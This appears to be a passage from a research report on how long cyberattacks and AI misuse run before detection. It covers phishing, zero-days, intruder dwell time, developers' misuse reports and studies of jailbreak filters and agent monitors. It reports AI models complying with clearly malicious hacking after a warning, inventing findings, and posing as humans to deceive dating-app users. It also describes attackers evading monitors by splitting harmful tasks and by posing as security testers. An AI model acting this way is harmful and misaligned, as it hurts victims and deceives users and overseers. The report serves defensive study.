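Nine of the 20 largest campaigns lasted six days or less, and they drew 38% of the visits to all 20. A nine-hour delay matters much more in a campaign that attracts nearly 50,000 visits in a day than in one that lasts 259 days, where nearly all the victims arrive after those nine hours.

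The long campaigns survived because finding an address did not stop the operation behind it. Some sites showed security scanners a harmless page or a false notice that the domain had been suspended. Others gave each visitor an address that nobody else could open. When the researchers reported such sites, the attackers had often moved to a new address on the same server before the block took effect. To stop such a campaign, defenders need to block all of its addresses together. Finding each one a few hours sooner would achieve much less.

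*PhishLumos* (2025) describes a newer system that starts from a single address and writes rules to catch the rest of the phishing campaign. In at least half of the campaigns tested, its rules covered every known address. It produced them a median of eight days before experts at Japan's computer emergency centre had verified the sites. It also found 77,391 new addresses, of which 80.5% were later flagged by at least one of 90 security scanners. That is an easy test to pass, and some of the other addresses may have been false alarms.

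This concentration also makes average detection times misleading. A defender could halve the average by catching thousands of small sites sooner and still protect few people if the largest campaigns lasted as long as before.

### Five days between the theft and the loss

Financial loss can come days after a password is stolen. Among the customers who visited the phishing sites, 7.42% later suffered a fraudulent transaction, on average 5.19 days after the visit. The earliest frauds came within an hour, most of the rest accumulated steadily over two weeks, and about 4% came later.

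A company that learns of the theft a day late can therefore still prevent much of the fraud by locking the account or changing the password. This matters because, for most victims, the phishing site was found too late to protect their passwords. During the study, Oest and colleagues told the company about tens of thousands of visits to phishing sites so that it could secure the customers' accounts, and the company adopted their system permanently.

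This remedy works only if the company knows whose password the attacker has. Another 10.8 million visits came from people it could not match to an account, though some of these visitors were probably the attackers. Some phishing sites also collected identity documents and selfies, which a criminal could use at other companies long after the victim had changed her password. The login details of 64% of the defrauded customers later appeared in public collections of stolen data, after 6.92 days on average. This suggests that criminals usually took the money before passing the details on.

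Attackers may now act much sooner. *An average of 8 minutes is all hackers need to log in* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes attacks on businesses in which intruders used stolen credentials within minutes. Logging in comes before making a fraudulent payment, so this doesn't show that fraud has sped up from five days to eight minutes. But if an intruder wants to read a company's email, the harm begins at the login, so the company doesn't have the five days that a bank has to act before a fraudulent payment.

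### Ten months before anyone knew

Some attacks stay hidden for much longer than phishing. A *zero-day attack* exploits a software flaw that isn't yet public, so users have no patch to install and antivirus programs have no known pattern to scan for.

Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, measured these attacks after the fact. The security company Symantec kept a record of the programs that 11 million of its customers' computers had downloaded since February 2008. The researchers listed malicious files known to exploit particular flaws, then searched the record for the first time each file appeared. If a computer had downloaded the file before the flaw became public, they counted it as a zero-day attack.

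The study found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, 11 of which had not previously been recognised as zero-days. The attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure, with a median of eight months and a range from 19 days to 30 months. These durations are minimums, because an attack could have begun before the records did or on computers outside the sample. The method also missed many known zero-days, including those used in attacks on websites and by malware that changes its own code.

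Most of these attacks reached very few computers. Three of the flaws accounted for about 20,000, 450,000 and 1.5 million machines in the sample, while attackers used the other 15 against only 236 machines in total. The number of machines is a poor measure of damage, because an intruder who spends eight months on one engineer's computer may steal more of value than a worm that infects a thousand home PCs.

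Once a flaw became public, the number of attacks through it rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000. Other criminals could then copy the method and use it against anyone who had not yet installed the patch. Discovering the original attack can therefore set off a much larger second wave, even though disclosure also allows people to protect themselves.

The increase in harm was probably much smaller than the increase in attacks. Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads of malicious files before disclosure but antivirus detections afterwards, and an attack that the software detects will often fail. In a later article, *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (2013), they note that security experts disagree about whether faster patches justify the extra attacks. Criminals also prepare for disclosure. Some buyers pay for a secret flaw in instalments and stop paying if a patch appears.

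### How long intruders stay hidden now

The zero-day data are about 15 years old. Mandiant, a part of Google that investigates break-ins, has more recent figures on *dwell time*, which is how long an intruder is inside a network before anyone detects the intrusion. Its report *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) puts the median dwell time at 14 days in 2025, up from 11 days in the previous year's report. The median was 122 days in cases of espionage and in cases where North Koreans had obtained IT jobs under false pretences. Intruders who used a program called BRICKSTORM stayed hidden for nearly 400 days.

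Mandiant (2026) attributes much of the rise to intruders who hide in *edge devices*, such as the routers and firewalls that connect a company to the internet. These devices usually can't run monitoring software. Many companies also delete their activity logs after 90 days, so a company that discovers a 400-day intrusion may never find out how it began or everything the intruder took.

Criminals who want money quickly behave differently. They often divide the work, with one group breaking in and another stealing data or encrypting files for ransom. In 2022 the median time between the break-in and the hand-over to the second group was more than eight hours. By 2025 it was 22 seconds, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools as it breaks in. This leaves security teams almost no time to deal with a seemingly minor infection before the more dangerous group can enter.

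Fadilpašić (2026), in *Almost half of ransomware victims have data stolen*, reports that almost half of ransomware victims lose data before they detect the intrusion. In 2025 an extortion group exploited a previously unknown flaw in Oracle's business software. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, date suspicious activity to 10 July and the first confirmed attacks to 9 August, weeks before Oracle had a patch. The group emailed executives in late September to say that it had their data. If that email was a company's first warning, the company could not have kept its data private, however quickly it responded.

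Charrier and colleagues counted 90 flaws that attackers exploited in 2025 before a patch was available, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. They think the number for edge devices is too low, since defenders struggle to see what happens on them.

### How soon attackers use a new flaw

Companies that track attacks give very different answers to this question:

- Mandiant's estimate of the average time to exploit a flaw is minus seven days, measured from the release of the patch. In other words, attackers typically strike first.
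- The security company VulnCheck looked at flaws first known to be exploited in the first half of 2026. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, gives a median of 80 days from a flaw's publication to the first known attack, down from 120 days in 2025.
- Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, takes that share from data that the security company Rapid7 gathered in the third quarter of 2026.
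- CrowdStrike, another security company, studied flaws for which somebody had published working attack code. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *Attackers weaponise public research within minutes*, attackers exploited 91% of them within 48 hours, and in the fastest case within 35 minutes.

The figures conflict less than they seem to, because the companies count different flaws and start measuring time from different events. VulnCheck includes old flaws that attackers start exploiting years after publication, which lengthens its median. Mandiant's average can fall below zero if attackers use some flaws long before a patch exists. CrowdStrike leaves out flaws that attackers would have to work out for themselves.

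It is also unclear how much AI has changed the pace. *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) concludes that AI has already had a measurable effect on both discovery and exploitation. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer whose AI agents found a way to exploit a flaw before the public patch, using little more than a rumour about it.

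VulnCheck's numbers are less dramatic. Of the flaws exploited in the first half of 2026, about 23% were attacked on or before the day they were published. That is down from 29% in 2025 and close to the 2024 share reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026). Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI's help, roughly the same rate as for other flaws. But his data end in June, so they don't cover attackers' use of the stronger models released later in the year.

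An attack that began on 31 August shows how fast a first wave can now be. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes one person directing a few hundred AI agents against software that schools and offices use to manage printers. The agents wrote attacks on two flaws that had become public four days earlier, and broke into their first real victim in under four hours. When the main campaign started the next morning, it compromised 11 organisations in 26 seconds. The security company GreyNoise eventually counted 395 victims in 48 countries.

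No investigator could have saved those 11 organisations once the campaign started, though a patch installed beforehand might have. But they were less than 3% of the total, so the value of a fast response depended on how quickly the other 384 were compromised. The agents ran on a cheap model with openly available weights, so no AI developer could end the campaign by closing an account.

### Which attacks faster detection weakens

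Faster detection prevents the most harm when an attack does its damage over time. In mass phishing, victims arrive over many hours, and the thieves usually take days to use what they have stolen. The invented romance scam also takes its money gradually. In both cases, the block must also keep the attacker from resuming. The 259-day phishing campaign kept finding victims despite losing one address after another.

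A faster investigation does little against an attack that achieves its aim in seconds or minutes. If an intruder copies a customer database within an hour of breaking in, a company that cuts its detection lag from 14 days to two may protect its other systems, but the customers' data has already been stolen. Only a measure that acts before the theft, or automatically during it, can protect that data. Likewise, detecting misuse later does not take back working malware that an AI system has already written for a user.

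Long-running espionage falls somewhere between the two. An intruder who stays for 122 days can keep stealing new documents, so finding him in the second week could prevent a lot of harm, unless he took the most valuable files first. But these intrusions last so long because nobody recognises them, and hiring more people to review alarms won't help if the intrusion doesn't set any off. The defender needs a new way to detect the intruder, such as monitoring the routers where he hides.

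## What AI misuse achieved before accounts were closed

Phishing researchers could track victims hour by hour because a company's servers recorded their visits. AI developers have not published comparable records. They describe selected operations after closing the accounts, and seldom report both how long the misuse lasted and what damage it did.

### What Anthropic's September 2026 report covers

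Many of the best-documented cases come from Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report. It describes about 40 operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in hacking, influence operations, surveillance, scams, biology, conventional weapons and distillation. Anthropic's bans over the same period ran into the millions. The company chose the most notable and novel cases and warns that they are not typical, so they are evidence of what misuse can achieve before a ban but not of what it usually achieves.

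For most cases Anthropic gives neither the date of the first misuse nor the date of the ban, so nobody outside the company can calculate the detection lag. It also gives no totals for victims, stolen money or stolen data.

Anthropic reports who noticed the misuse in only some of the cases. It found seven of the nine influence operations through its own monitoring and investigations, and two through tips, one from outside researchers and one from OpenAI. These counts leave out any operations it missed. It mostly does not say who noticed the hacking cases. Microsoft described in July 2026 how attackers were using hotel Wi-Fi to infect guests' devices, and Anthropic's September report attributes the same method to a Russian espionage group that used Claude. The report doesn't make clear which company noticed first.

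### Weeks of hacking on stolen keys

Companies that build software on an AI model connect to it with an *API key*, a kind of password that also determines who pays. Someone who steals a key can use the model for free, and the activity appears in the developer's records as the key owner's. Hackers in several of Anthropic's cases used stolen keys.

Anthropic uses the code GTG-50014 (Generative Threat Group) for suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters. They worked separately, with their own tools. One used a stolen key for about three weeks, broke into a French retail chain with it, probed an identity platform and continued an attack on a nonprofit. Another broke into an online software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. This affiliate also collected login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the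 work.

The three weeks and the 200 customers belong to different attackers, so they do not show what three weeks of access leads to. But each case gives some indication of how quickly defenders needed to act. If the owner or Anthropic had cancelled the stolen key after a week, some of the later targets might have escaped. After the theft of the login tokens, a two-day response would have been too slow to protect any of the 40 companies.

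Other break-ins by the same collective did more damage. The hackers stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers and millions of payment card records. A breach of another software supplier exposed data from thousands of its customers. At one company, the hackers were stealing data in bulk within hours of first getting in.

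GTG-50029 was a single French-speaking hacktivist, someone who hacks for political reasons. In the spring of 2026, the hacker attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, along with their software suppliers. For a month, the hacker relied entirely on stolen keys. The hacker tracked 42 targets and got inside at least 14. The hacker stole between 12 and 26 gigabytes of material, including records of party donors and members, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and students' applications, some of them from minors. About 140,000 records, which included people's political opinions, came from one campaign-management platform.

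The hacktivist combined this material with tens of millions of rows of data, some of it from earlier leaks, and published a search service on the dark web. Visitors could search by name for people affiliated with the targeted political movement. Cancelling the keys would stop the hacktivist from using Claude to extend the service, but would not take the service down or retrieve the data. The hacktivist did all of this in about a month, which is how long the developer in the example safety case described earlier gives itself to correct a failure.

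GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal operation, first targeted hotel booking and financial technology companies. It took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and hoped to make between $1.5 million and $2.5 million through extortion or by selling the data. It then turned to the AI industry, stole one supplier's keys to several developers' models, and attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. Its declared aim was to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but it tried more than a dozen routes and all of them failed.

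Anthropic does not say how many of the thirty companies the criminals got into. They targeted seven or eight companies a day, so an investigator who reviewed the suspicious activity once a week could easily have missed the whole campaign while it was happening.

### A ten-day response to espionage

Anthropic published a discovery date for one earlier case, described in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). GTG-1002, a group that Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored, attacked about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

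Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and banned accounts over the next ten days as it identified them. It gives no start date, so we don't know how long the campaign ran before it was detected. The attackers had told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences. According to Anthropic, this kept them unnoticed long enough to launch the campaign, but their sustained activity eventually triggered detection.

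An automated attacker can carry out many operations in ten days, even if that delay seems short to investigators. In Anthropic's example of a theft from a database, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. With an account that stayed open for all ten days, the group would have had time for at least 40 such thefts in succession. The real number was probably far lower, since the group got into only a few organisations.

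The bans may not have ended the spying. Anthropic found signs that the group had given other teams access to victims' networks once the first intrusions had succeeded. Those teams could continue spying without Claude.

### The theft from the Mexican government

The Israeli security start-up Gambit Security revealed another large intrusion in February 2026. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that someone used Claude to attack Mexican government agencies from December 2025 and stole tax and voter information. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026), an incident record with an AI-generated summary, puts the stolen data at 150 gigabytes.

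The published accounts disagree about the basic facts:

- **Length.** Claims Journal gives roughly a month. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* gives two and a half months, ending in mid-February.
- **Victims.** Paganini (2026), in *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies*, counts ten agencies and a financial institution, while Live Science counts nine agencies.
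- **Attackers.** Live Science describes a small group. SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies* describes a single hacker.

Some of these differences may come from Gambit's continuing investigation. The attacker may also have used Claude for only part of a longer operation, since OpenAI's GPT-4.1 helped analyse the stolen data. Nearly all the published details come from Gambit, which sells security services and benefits from attention to such attacks.

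Claude first warned the user about apparent malicious intent, then complied and ran thousands of commands on government networks. Schneier on Security's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* quotes a news report that Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. This suggests an outsider alerted the company after the data had been stolen, though Anthropic may already have been suspicious. If the attack had ended by then, the ban could only prevent another one.

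The theft happened during the period covered by Anthropic's September report, but no case in the report matches it. A developer's list of notable cases can therefore omit even a major theft that the press had already covered.

### What the scammers' own messages reveal

Chatbot developers can see a scammer's messages but usually can't see how much money victims lost. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that ran investment, romance and gambling scams and impersonated police officers. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp, which the scammers used to contact people. The scammers' conversations suggested that they had dealt with hundreds of targets and that some victims had lost thousands of dollars each. OpenAI could not verify those losses and does not know the total.

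The same problem affects the Indonesian romance scam that inspired the invented example. The scammers' messages suggested to OpenAI that they were making thousands of dollars a day. But some figures in their daily reports were amounts they planned to take from each victim in a final payment. Scam workers also have reason to exaggerate their results to supervisors.

OpenAI found a third group posing as lawyers who could recover money that people had lost in earlier scams. The FBI published a warning about this scheme in August 2025, and OpenAI described its bans in February 2026. OpenAI may have closed the accounts well before it published, so the six-month gap does not measure its delay in closing them.

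Anthropic could count people more precisely in one case because Claude wrote the messages. A Chinese app studio, GTG-15001, ran more than 20 dating apps that promised human company. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented characters talked to at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages, an average of up to 94 per person. Users paid for more messages and matches. Some told the characters about serious illness, and the characters kept posing as humans. Anthropic does not estimate how much users spent, how long the apps had been running, or how much distress the deception caused.

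### Propaganda with and without an audience

The Central African radio operation described earlier, GTG-04001, also used Claude to forge gendarmerie and defence ministry documents. Claude refused the most dangerous request, to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. All Eyes on Wagner, an outside project that investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner, alerted Anthropic to the operation.

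Most of the influence operations in the September report reached far fewer people. Anthropic placed eight of the nine on the Breakout Scale: one in category one, three in category two, three in category three, and the radio operation in category four. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two more campaigns, one blaming data centres for rising electricity bills and the other attacking American tariffs. The operators made a real attempt to deceive people, but their posts drew little or no visible response, and OpenAI found no sign that the posts had spread beyond the operators' own activity.

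The radio operation's main advantage was its broadcaster, so developers who want to limit the harm from propaganda may do better to look first for users with access to a real audience than for those who generate the most text.

### Weapons software before and after a ban

GTG-87001, a group in northern Yemen, used Claude in place of software engineers on three weapons programmes: a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why.

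Anthropic has no evidence that the group put a working weapon into service. But the ban came late, after the software work had led to a physical launch. By then the group had also built a simulation toolkit that runs without Claude, so it could continue some of its work.

In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards and runs on the service's own computers with a different AI model. Anthropic's ban stopped the consultant from getting more help from Claude, but the platform can keep operating.

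Anthropic caught some projects earlier. In June 2026 it banned an account used to build a commercial system for profiling social media users in Iran and the Gulf. The system was being piloted, and Anthropic found no evidence that its builders had used the later, more intrusive stages against real people.

### The cases side by side

The table marks missing dates as "not published". "Start" means the earliest activity for which the source gives a date, which may be later than the first harmful use.

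| Case | Start | Discovery and who noticed | Harm done | Main unknowns | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, GTG-1002 | Not published | Mid-September 2025, Anthropic | A handful of intrusions among about 30 targets | Detection lag; value of the stolen data | Anthropic |
| Mexican government | December 2025 | Public in February 2026, Gambit Security | Theft of tax and voter data from nine or ten agencies | Length; date of the ban; later use of the data | Claims Journal, Live Science, Paganini |
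| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, GTG-50014 | Not published; one stolen key in use for about three weeks | Not published | Data from about 200 customers in one breach and thousands in another | Detection lag; ransoms paid | Anthropic |
| Hacktivist, GTG-50029 | Spring 2026; about a month on stolen keys | Not published | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets; personal data made public | Who noticed; harm to the people exposed | Anthropic |
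| Attacks on AI companies, GTG-50020 | Not published; about four days for the main campaign | Not published | Theft of one supplier's keys; 26 gigabytes from an earlier victim | Number of AI companies breached; money received | Anthropic |
| Yemeni weapons group, GTG-87001 | Not published | Date not published, Anthropic | A rocket test that apparently failed | Later progress without Claude | Anthropic |
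| Central African radio, GTG-04001 | Not published | Date not published, All Eyes on Wagner | Daily propaganda broadcasts; forged documents | Size of the audience; effect on listeners | Anthropic |
| Dating apps, GTG-15001 | Not published; two weeks of activity measured in April 2026 | Date not published, Anthropic | Deception of at least 25,000 people | Money lost; total length | Anthropic |
| Cambodian scam network | Not published | Early to mid-2026, WhatsApp | Contact with perhaps hundreds of people | Number of victims; total losses | OpenAI |

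When Anthropic reports a duration, it is usually how long some activity continued. It can include both the detection lag and the response time, and may leave out earlier misuse that investigators did not find.

A few other cases give an upper or lower limit on how long the misuse lasted. A Russian team started work on software for a drone swarm in mid-May 2026, and Anthropic's report covers bans up to August, so the company took no more than about three and a half months to stop it. By then the team had loaded some of its code onto real hardware. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the earliest activity it observed to the first week of July 2026 and was published on 30 September, so the observed activity lasted at most about 13 weeks. The French advertising agency's network of fake news sites, described earlier, appears to have lasted at least eleven weeks.

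These cases are too few and too carefully selected to give an average, but they show that serious misuse can last for weeks even at companies with dedicated investigators, and that some attackers need only hours to do harm.

### Harm attempted, harm achieved and harm due to AI

The number of targets can make an operation look much more damaging than it was. GTG-1002 attacked about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. The hacktivist broke into a third of 42 targets. Another group, which included two Chinese undergraduates, targeted about 50 organisations, and Anthropic describes three successful thefts or break-ins. Together, the three operations targeted more than 100 organisations, most of which have no confirmed breach.

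It is harder to work out how much of the harm AI added. Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of GTG-1002's tactical work, and SC Media reports that Claude ran about 75% of the remote commands in the Mexican attack. These figures measure how the attackers split the work with Claude, not how much harm they could have done without it.

Suppose the Mexican attacker could have broken into three of the nine agencies in the same time without AI. AI would then account for the other six break-ins, whatever share of the commands it ran. If the attacker could have broken into all nine without AI but would have needed a year, AI would account only for the attack's speed. That speed could still matter a great deal, because a slower attack would have given the agencies a year to notice it.

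There is some evidence that AI contributed a lot. Anthropic believes that campaigns like the hacktivist's would have required many skilled people a year earlier. It also observes that attackers can now target victims who were previously not worth the effort. But Anthropic is judging its own model's contribution and cannot observe what the same person would have done without Claude.

Other evidence points to a smaller effect. None of the hacking operations in the September report depended on an entirely new technique. Claude also hampered GTG-1002 by exaggerating its findings and sometimes inventing them, including login details that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

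OpenAI has unusual evidence of what one user did after a model refused to help. The user, who was linked to Chinese law enforcement, asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it declined. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's models. If so, ChatGPT's help with the planning would probably have made little difference. But the user belonged to an effort with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and a lone operator might have given up.

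In a Russian-linked influence operation, some posts from a single AI-generated batch drew tens of thousands of views while others drew almost none. OpenAI concluded that the popularity of the accounts that posted them mattered more than the use of AI.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) concluded that attackers were generally using AI to speed up old methods and were not gaining new offensive abilities. Much stronger models have been released since then. Even if the conclusion still holds, working faster would let attackers do more harm before they are blocked. An attacker who works three times as fast can reach three times as many victims in the same time before detection.

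### More dangerous hackers among the banned accounts

Individual cases cannot show whether misuse is becoming more serious. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) looked for a trend in 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched what each user did to a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques and recorded 13,873 observations.

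They then gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of scores for the threat the user posed, the model's contribution to the harm requested, and the observed or potential impact. The share of users who scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second.

Because the score adds up its parts, a user who creates working malware can score highly even if nobody has found a victim. This is sensible for deciding which accounts to investigate, since a developer should not wait for a victim before acting. But it means the rise from 33.5% to 56.1% does not measure a rise in damage.

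Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may also explain part of the increase. They studied only accounts with enough detail to classify, and investigators may have gathered more detail on serious attackers as the year went on. The trend would be more convincing if it also appeared in a random sample of banned accounts, or in victims' reports.

The users' requests did change in a way that fits a real increase in risk. Requests related to developing attack tools fell by 12% between the two halves of the year, and those related to phishing fell by 8.6%. Requests to find accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%, and those to automate the removal of data rose by 6.2%. These shifts suggest that more users had already broken in when they asked for help.

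Most of the 832 banned users were still at an early stage of an attack. About 69% used Claude to develop tools, mainly malware, while only 54 (6.5%) used it to move between computers inside a victim's network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all 832.

This difference affects how much time a developer has to stop an attack. A hacker who asks for malware still has to deliver it, so a ban a day later may prevent the attack if the malware is unfinished. But when a hacker asks an AI agent to search a company's network, the hacker is already inside and may have the data before the developer recognises the misuse. If more hackers use agents this way, the same detection lag will allow more harm.

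The most dangerous users do not always use the most techniques. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 but used only 30 of the catalogued techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users, so a detector that looked for an unusually wide range of techniques would not have singled it out. It differed mainly in the software it had built around Claude, which linked the stages of an attack with little human involvement.

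Anthropic has since changed its detectors to look for this kind of automation. It also immediately blocks some requests to its most capable models, including those for ransomware and mass data theft.

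## Whether bans and retrained detectors keep attackers out

A developer that catches an attacker usually closes the account to keep the person out and retrains its detectors to recognize the method the person used. These measures have a lasting effect only if the attacker can't return and can't find another method that works, with this model or a different one.

### How fast a filter can learn a new attack

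Filters can learn to block a new kind of attack from very few examples. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) took one successful example of each of six kinds of jailbreak and had a language model write up to 1,000 imitations of each. They then trained a filter on the imitations and on harmless prompts. The best version cut the success rate of further jailbreaks of the same kinds by 99.6%. When the researchers altered the attacks, for instance by hiding requests in a code the filter hadn't seen, it still cut the success rate by 93.6%.

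That leaves a persistent attacker some chance. If an attack worked half the time before the update, an altered version would work about 3% of the time afterwards, and someone who made 22 independent attempts would have a roughly even chance of succeeding at least once. Bans help by limiting the number of attempts. Peng and colleagues also assumed that the developer could recognise successful jailbreaks afterwards, so their results concern response time, not detection lag. They warn that rapid updating may not be enough when a single answer can do substantial harm.

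*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method in a commercial filter, which the security company Sangfor sells to protect its customers' chatbots. Staff confirm a new threat and collect at least 30 examples, which can come from real attacks, red-team exercises or published research. AI agents then write and check about 4,000 training samples, retrain the filter and test it. The process takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. It took 40 to 90 hours when staff did it by hand. From April to June 2026, the system closed 14 of 15 gaps by itself. It failed twice on the remaining gap, an attack in a language with little training data, and staff took over.

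The updates also reduced false alarms. In a test on role-playing prompts, the original filter flagged 67% of the harmless ones and the updated filter flagged 1.7%, while both caught about 98% of the harmful ones.

Two of the researchers work at Sangfor, so the company was partly judging its own product. More seriously, the figures leave out the detection lag, because timing starts only when staff begin to confirm a threat. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), an earlier self-updating system, needed a median of only two update steps to reach its best defence against a new wave of jailbreaks, but it learns only from prompts that look unusual. When Ming and colleagues tested it on two new kinds of misinformation written as ordinary text, it detected nothing and never adapted. Banks have the same problem with fraud that resembles everyday shopping.

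### Alarms that come too early

When an AI agent carries out a long task, a detector also has to raise the alarm at the right moment. For *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) built 9,429 artificial records of agents working on code. In some of them, the agent departs from its task at a known step, for instance by copying secret data or deleting a database. The main test used 216 separate records, half of them harmless. An alarm counted as timely if it came at the first harmful step or within the next three.

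| Detector | Harmful runs flagged | Timely alarms, as a share of harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model judging each step | 95.4% | 89% | 5.6% |
| 847 text patterns | 86.1% | 23% | 77.8% |
| 23 categories of behavioural rule | 24.1% | 8% | 25.0% |
| Text patterns first, AI model for uncertain steps | 75.9% | 40% | 44.4% |

The text patterns flagged 86% of the harmful runs, but they also flagged most of the harmless ones, so many of the correct flags were probably due to chance. The flags came an average of five steps before anything had gone wrong, and their timing was no better than picking a step at random.

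The AI judge did far better, but it would still raise many false alarms where abuse is rare. In the earlier example of a million conversations, 1,000 of them abusive, it would correctly flag 954 but also raise about 56,000 false alarms. Its detections were also late more often when agents gave themselves extra permissions, with only 72% timely.

StepShield concerns agents that go wrong, but Pramod and colleagues tested misuse by people, using about 6,200 artificial records. In some, a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking requests. In others, an outsider uses *prompt injection*, hiding instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. The researchers compared 17 monitor set-ups and allowed each to flag at most 10% of harmless records.

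On the split-up tasks, most monitors flagged 78% to 96% of the harmful records. But the first flag fell inside the harm window in only 14% to 50% of those records. The window runs from the agent's first harmful commitment to the completion of the user's goal, and nearly all the badly timed flags came too early. Prompt injection was easier, and the best monitor placed its first flag inside the window 95% of the time.

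An early alarm can be correct, because a user who splits up a harmful task intends harm from the first message, and stopping the agent during the preparations would prevent it. Pramod and colleagues give early flags no credit because the early steps often do no direct harm, and a monitor that stops work so soon would be too disruptive. When they accepted flags up to four messages early, the share of well-timed flags rose by 14 to 27 percentage points for the five monitors they checked.

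The false alarms are harder to justify. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 10%, the maximum allowed, would raise 99,900 false alarms in the million conversations, and only about one alarm in 105 would be real. With most of the models tested, monitors that judge the assistant's actions also flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations in which it refused at the first harmful step. If each flag stops the conversation, this interrupts users for no benefit, though a refused request may give an investigator useful evidence about the person who made it.

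Real attackers also split up their work. Anthropic describes an Iranian operator who used Claude to develop malware and fake login pages aimed at people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the company's safeguards worked less consistently once the operator broke the work into smaller tasks. Pramod and colleagues caution that a good score on their benchmark is not evidence that a monitor would withstand someone trying to evade it.

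### Attackers who adapt to the repair

Repairing a failed defence works against attackers who reuse the same kind of attack. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, studied Tensor Trust, an online game in which players protect an account with written instructions to a chatbot and try to break into other players' accounts by sending messages to their chatbots. After players changed a defence that had failed, the success rate of the same family of attacks against them fell by 24.5 percentage points relative to other defenders.

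The attacks also spread. Players could read every attack against them, and within a week they had used 10% of the successful ones against someone else, compared with 0.03% of similar attacks they had not received. Likewise, a developer that blocks a jailbreak in its own model does not stop attackers from using it on other models.

A fix is much less secure against an attacker who keeps looking for a way around it. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) set an AI attacker against an AI defender that tried to fix flaws in software. The defender changed the code in 117 rounds, and the attacker won 115 of them. In one round, a test confirmed that the fix had stopped the original attack, but the attacker read the new code and found a way past it. The 117 rounds are not independent trials, because the agents continued from one round to the next. Someone misusing a chatbot has a harder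 task than an attacker who can read the fix, because the developer can keep its classifiers secret.

Anthropic found a similar contest between attackers and defenders in a real operation. GTG-20006, a group whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage, used AI to rebuild its hacking tools once security products recognised them. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and took email records from at least eight. Anthropic concludes that capable attackers can now, at least in theory, get past new detections faster than defenders can develop and release them.

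The group was evading the security products on its victims' devices, so the case doesn't show that Anthropic's own detectors become ineffective as quickly. There is still reason to close such an account even after a long delay, because without Claude the group must rebuild its tools more slowly or find another model to do it.

### Back within days of a ban

In May 2026 Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to enhance the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain. The work was planned for a military research institute and, like the bird flu research described earlier, could be used for defence or to cause harm.

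Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. Anthropic banned all the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that relayed the traffic, and informed the authorities and other AI companies.

The operator regained access within days. Within weeks, it was using subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform further, and its customers continued to reach Claude through other services. The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude edited some of the written results. Anthropic says it is still banning accounts connected with the platform as it detects them.

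This response was thorough, but it kept the operator out for only a few days. The classifier had done better, blocking every exchange connected with the original request, though it didn't prevent the later editing. A ban affects only the accounts a developer has identified, while a classifier can also check requests from new accounts. Developers therefore can't rely on bans to stop the most dangerous requests.

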